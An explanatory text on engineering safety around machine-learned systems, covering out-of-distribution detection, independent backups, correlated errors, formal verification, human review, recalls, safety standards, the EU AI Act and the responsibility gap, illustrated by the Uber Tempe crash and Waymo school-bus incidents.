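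Suppose, for example, that a few of the training photographs are dim because someone took them at dusk. In one world, the only unfamiliar inputs are X-rays, so the best detector accepts dim photographs. In another, a faulty camera produces many photographs that look just like the ones taken at dusk, so the best detector rejects them. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the detector must treat dim photographs the same way in both, and in at least one it will do worse than the best detector.

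Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which the task is learnable. For example, a large enough network can learn it if the two kinds of input never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but so large that the guarantee probably has little practical value. The paper's more useful lesson is that engineers have to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs they expect. For instance, they may reasonably assume that a broken camera produces blur, and train a detector on blurred pictures.

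A correct warning does not help if the rest of the system responds badly to it. Uber's program labelled the woman "other" several times, and Waymo's car detected the floodwater before driving into it.

### Independent backups

If one component may fail at any time, another can check its work. *Planning for Mistakes* calls this the doer-checker pattern. For example, a learned model might set a train's speed. A separate controller would measure how far the train leans in a curve and brake if it leans too much, regardless of how the model chose the speed.

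Uber's car already had a backup, an emergency braking system from Volvo that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own program was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for the brakes so both systems could run together.

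Two systems rarely fail independently, however, partly because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs, written separately, fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and never on the others. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on one input in a million. But they fail together on one in a hundred of the hard inputs, which is one in 10,000 of all inputs, or a hundred times as often.

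In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), which Butler and Finelli cited, Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of those cases, far more than independent failures would produce. Some students had made equivalent mistakes, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

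Learned models have even more in common, because their developers often use similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As language models improve, using one to check another may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

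A backup is less likely to fail at the same time as the main system if it measures something different. In bad light, a train door's camera and every model trained on its pictures may miss a passenger. A pressure sensor in the door can still stop it from closing on him because the sensor doesn't depend on light, though it can fail in other ways.

### Proving small properties

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves in a certain way for every input in some range. One method for neural networks follows the range of possible values through each layer. For example, if a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the final ranges show that the score for "brake" always exceeds the score for "continue",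 the network will output "brake" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the method ignores connections between values. It would put a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always zero. More exact methods avoid this but take much longer. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues used one to check networks designed to help drones avoid other aircraft, each with 300 units. They proved several properties, such as a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They also found an input for which a network violated a property it was supposed to have.

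Those networks had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so people could state in numbers what they wanted. Nobody can state in terms of pixels that a car must brake for every pedestrian, because nobody can define a pedestrian that way. Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular picture won't alter the label the network gives it. This rules out some adversarial examples near that picture but gives no assurance about other pictures.

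Verification may help more with the ordinary code around a learned component. Engineers could try to prove that a car never moves off while its software registers an extended stop arm. Attempting that proof might have exposed the conflict in Waymo's software, if someone had thought to specify the property. It would not help if the software failed to recognise the stop arm.

### Human review

A person can often recognise a situation that nobody included in the training data, but people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber's operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking.

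The investigators treat this as both a well-known effect of automation and one person's misconduct. Studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators have found that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom goes wrong, so improving a system can make the people monitoring it less attentive. Uber had made the job harder five months before the crash by removing a second employee from its cars. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that faced its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

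An attentive reviewer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, after the school-bus update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, does not explain the answer. The car had done what a designer would want of an uncertain system, which was to stop and ask. (Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.)

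*Planning for Mistakes* describes three options for designers: a system can act by itself, prompt a person to decide, or only offer information. People tend to dismiss frequent prompts without reading them, so the chapter recommends prompts for uncertain or high-stakes decisions that don't arise too often. It also recommends making actions reversible where possible, since a wrong thermostat setting matters little if someone can change it back.

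### Monitoring, incident reports and recalls

All these measures miss some errors, so engineers also need to detect errors in use and correct them quickly. Waymo dates the first known school-bus event of this kind to 22 September 2025. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the last car received the correction on 17 November. A carmaker that had to call customers into garages would need much longer. But a software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, can affect thousands of cars at once. At about two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covered some 16 million miles in those eight weeks, and police issued 12 citations that Waymo has linked to the fault.

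People outside Waymo found much of the evidence. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) records that NHTSA opened its first investigation because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. The agency knew of only one incident but inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others. In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses captured 23 violations by late January. The cameras were a useful check because they didn't depend on Waymo's software to detect a problem.

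The raw counts don't show whether the cars were worse than people. Waymo points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. There are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Even a favourable result would not excuse a known fault the company could correct.

A recall also releases new software, which needs testing just as the old version did. Engineers can add each discovered failure to a permanent set of tests, so that they notice if it returns in a later version. These tests protect well against the same failure but less well against similar ones, as the two sets of construction-zone incidents suggest.

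### Standards and legal duties

Traditional safety standards for cars deal mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a coding bug. In Tempe, every part worked as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers such dangers, which arise when a system has no fault but is inadequate for the situation. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. Developers have to make the known hazardous ones acceptably safe and search for unknown ones through test drives, simulation and analysis.

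The pedestrian in Tempe was a known kind of hazard, since Uber trained its operators to expect people like her. The interaction that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses was unknown until the company's engineers identified it in October 2025. No one can list the unknown hazards that remain, but developers can record how often new ones appear. If none appear, they can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate. That limit applies only to conditions like those in which they searched.

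UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. A developer might claim that the car handles pedestrians safely at night, divide this into claims about detection, prediction and braking, and attach test results to each. The standard lists many hazards that developers must consider, and it calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that could prove the argument wrong. A safety case for Uber's car would at least have needed a claim about jaywalkers. But a safety case can still omit hazards that neither its writers nor its assessors have imagined.

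ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, applies similar ideas to machine-learned components in road vehicles. It covers how developers derive safety requirements for a model, choose and check its data, and monitor it in use. Because developers can't fully specify the rule a model should follow, they set requirements for its data and for its measured performance under stated conditions.

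The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices law for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example with backups. Other articles require human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The Act does not require systems to be free of mistakes, and it leaves technical standards and regulators to settle much of what "appropriate" means.

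These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars are mostly outside these articles because the EU regulates them under separate vehicle laws.

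### Who is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who uses it against the instructions. But if a machine forms its own rules from experience, neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame them, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

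Critics reply that a person can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A company that releases a learning system knows it will make some errors nobody has predicted. The company chooses where to use the system, how fast it may move, what backups it has and when to withdraw it, and can be held responsible for those choices.

The Tempe crash supports the critics. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The learned component's errors were hard to predict, but people could have foreseen the need to guard against each of these factors.

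Matthias's argument is stronger in the early school-bus cases, where a reasonable engineer might have missed the interaction, but it weakens once the engineers know about the fault. By late November 2025, Waymo knew that its cars had passed stopped buses and that the school district wanted them off the road at certain hours. Waymo therefore knew the risk when it decided to keep its cars driving, though the decision may have been defensible if the update had greatly reduced that risk.

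Even if a company takes every reasonable precaution, its system may still harm someone in a way that nobody could have guarded against. Nobody may be morally to blame for that harm, as with some accidents involving ordinary machines. The law can still require the company to compensate the victim, because liability for defective products often doesn't depend on proof of fault.
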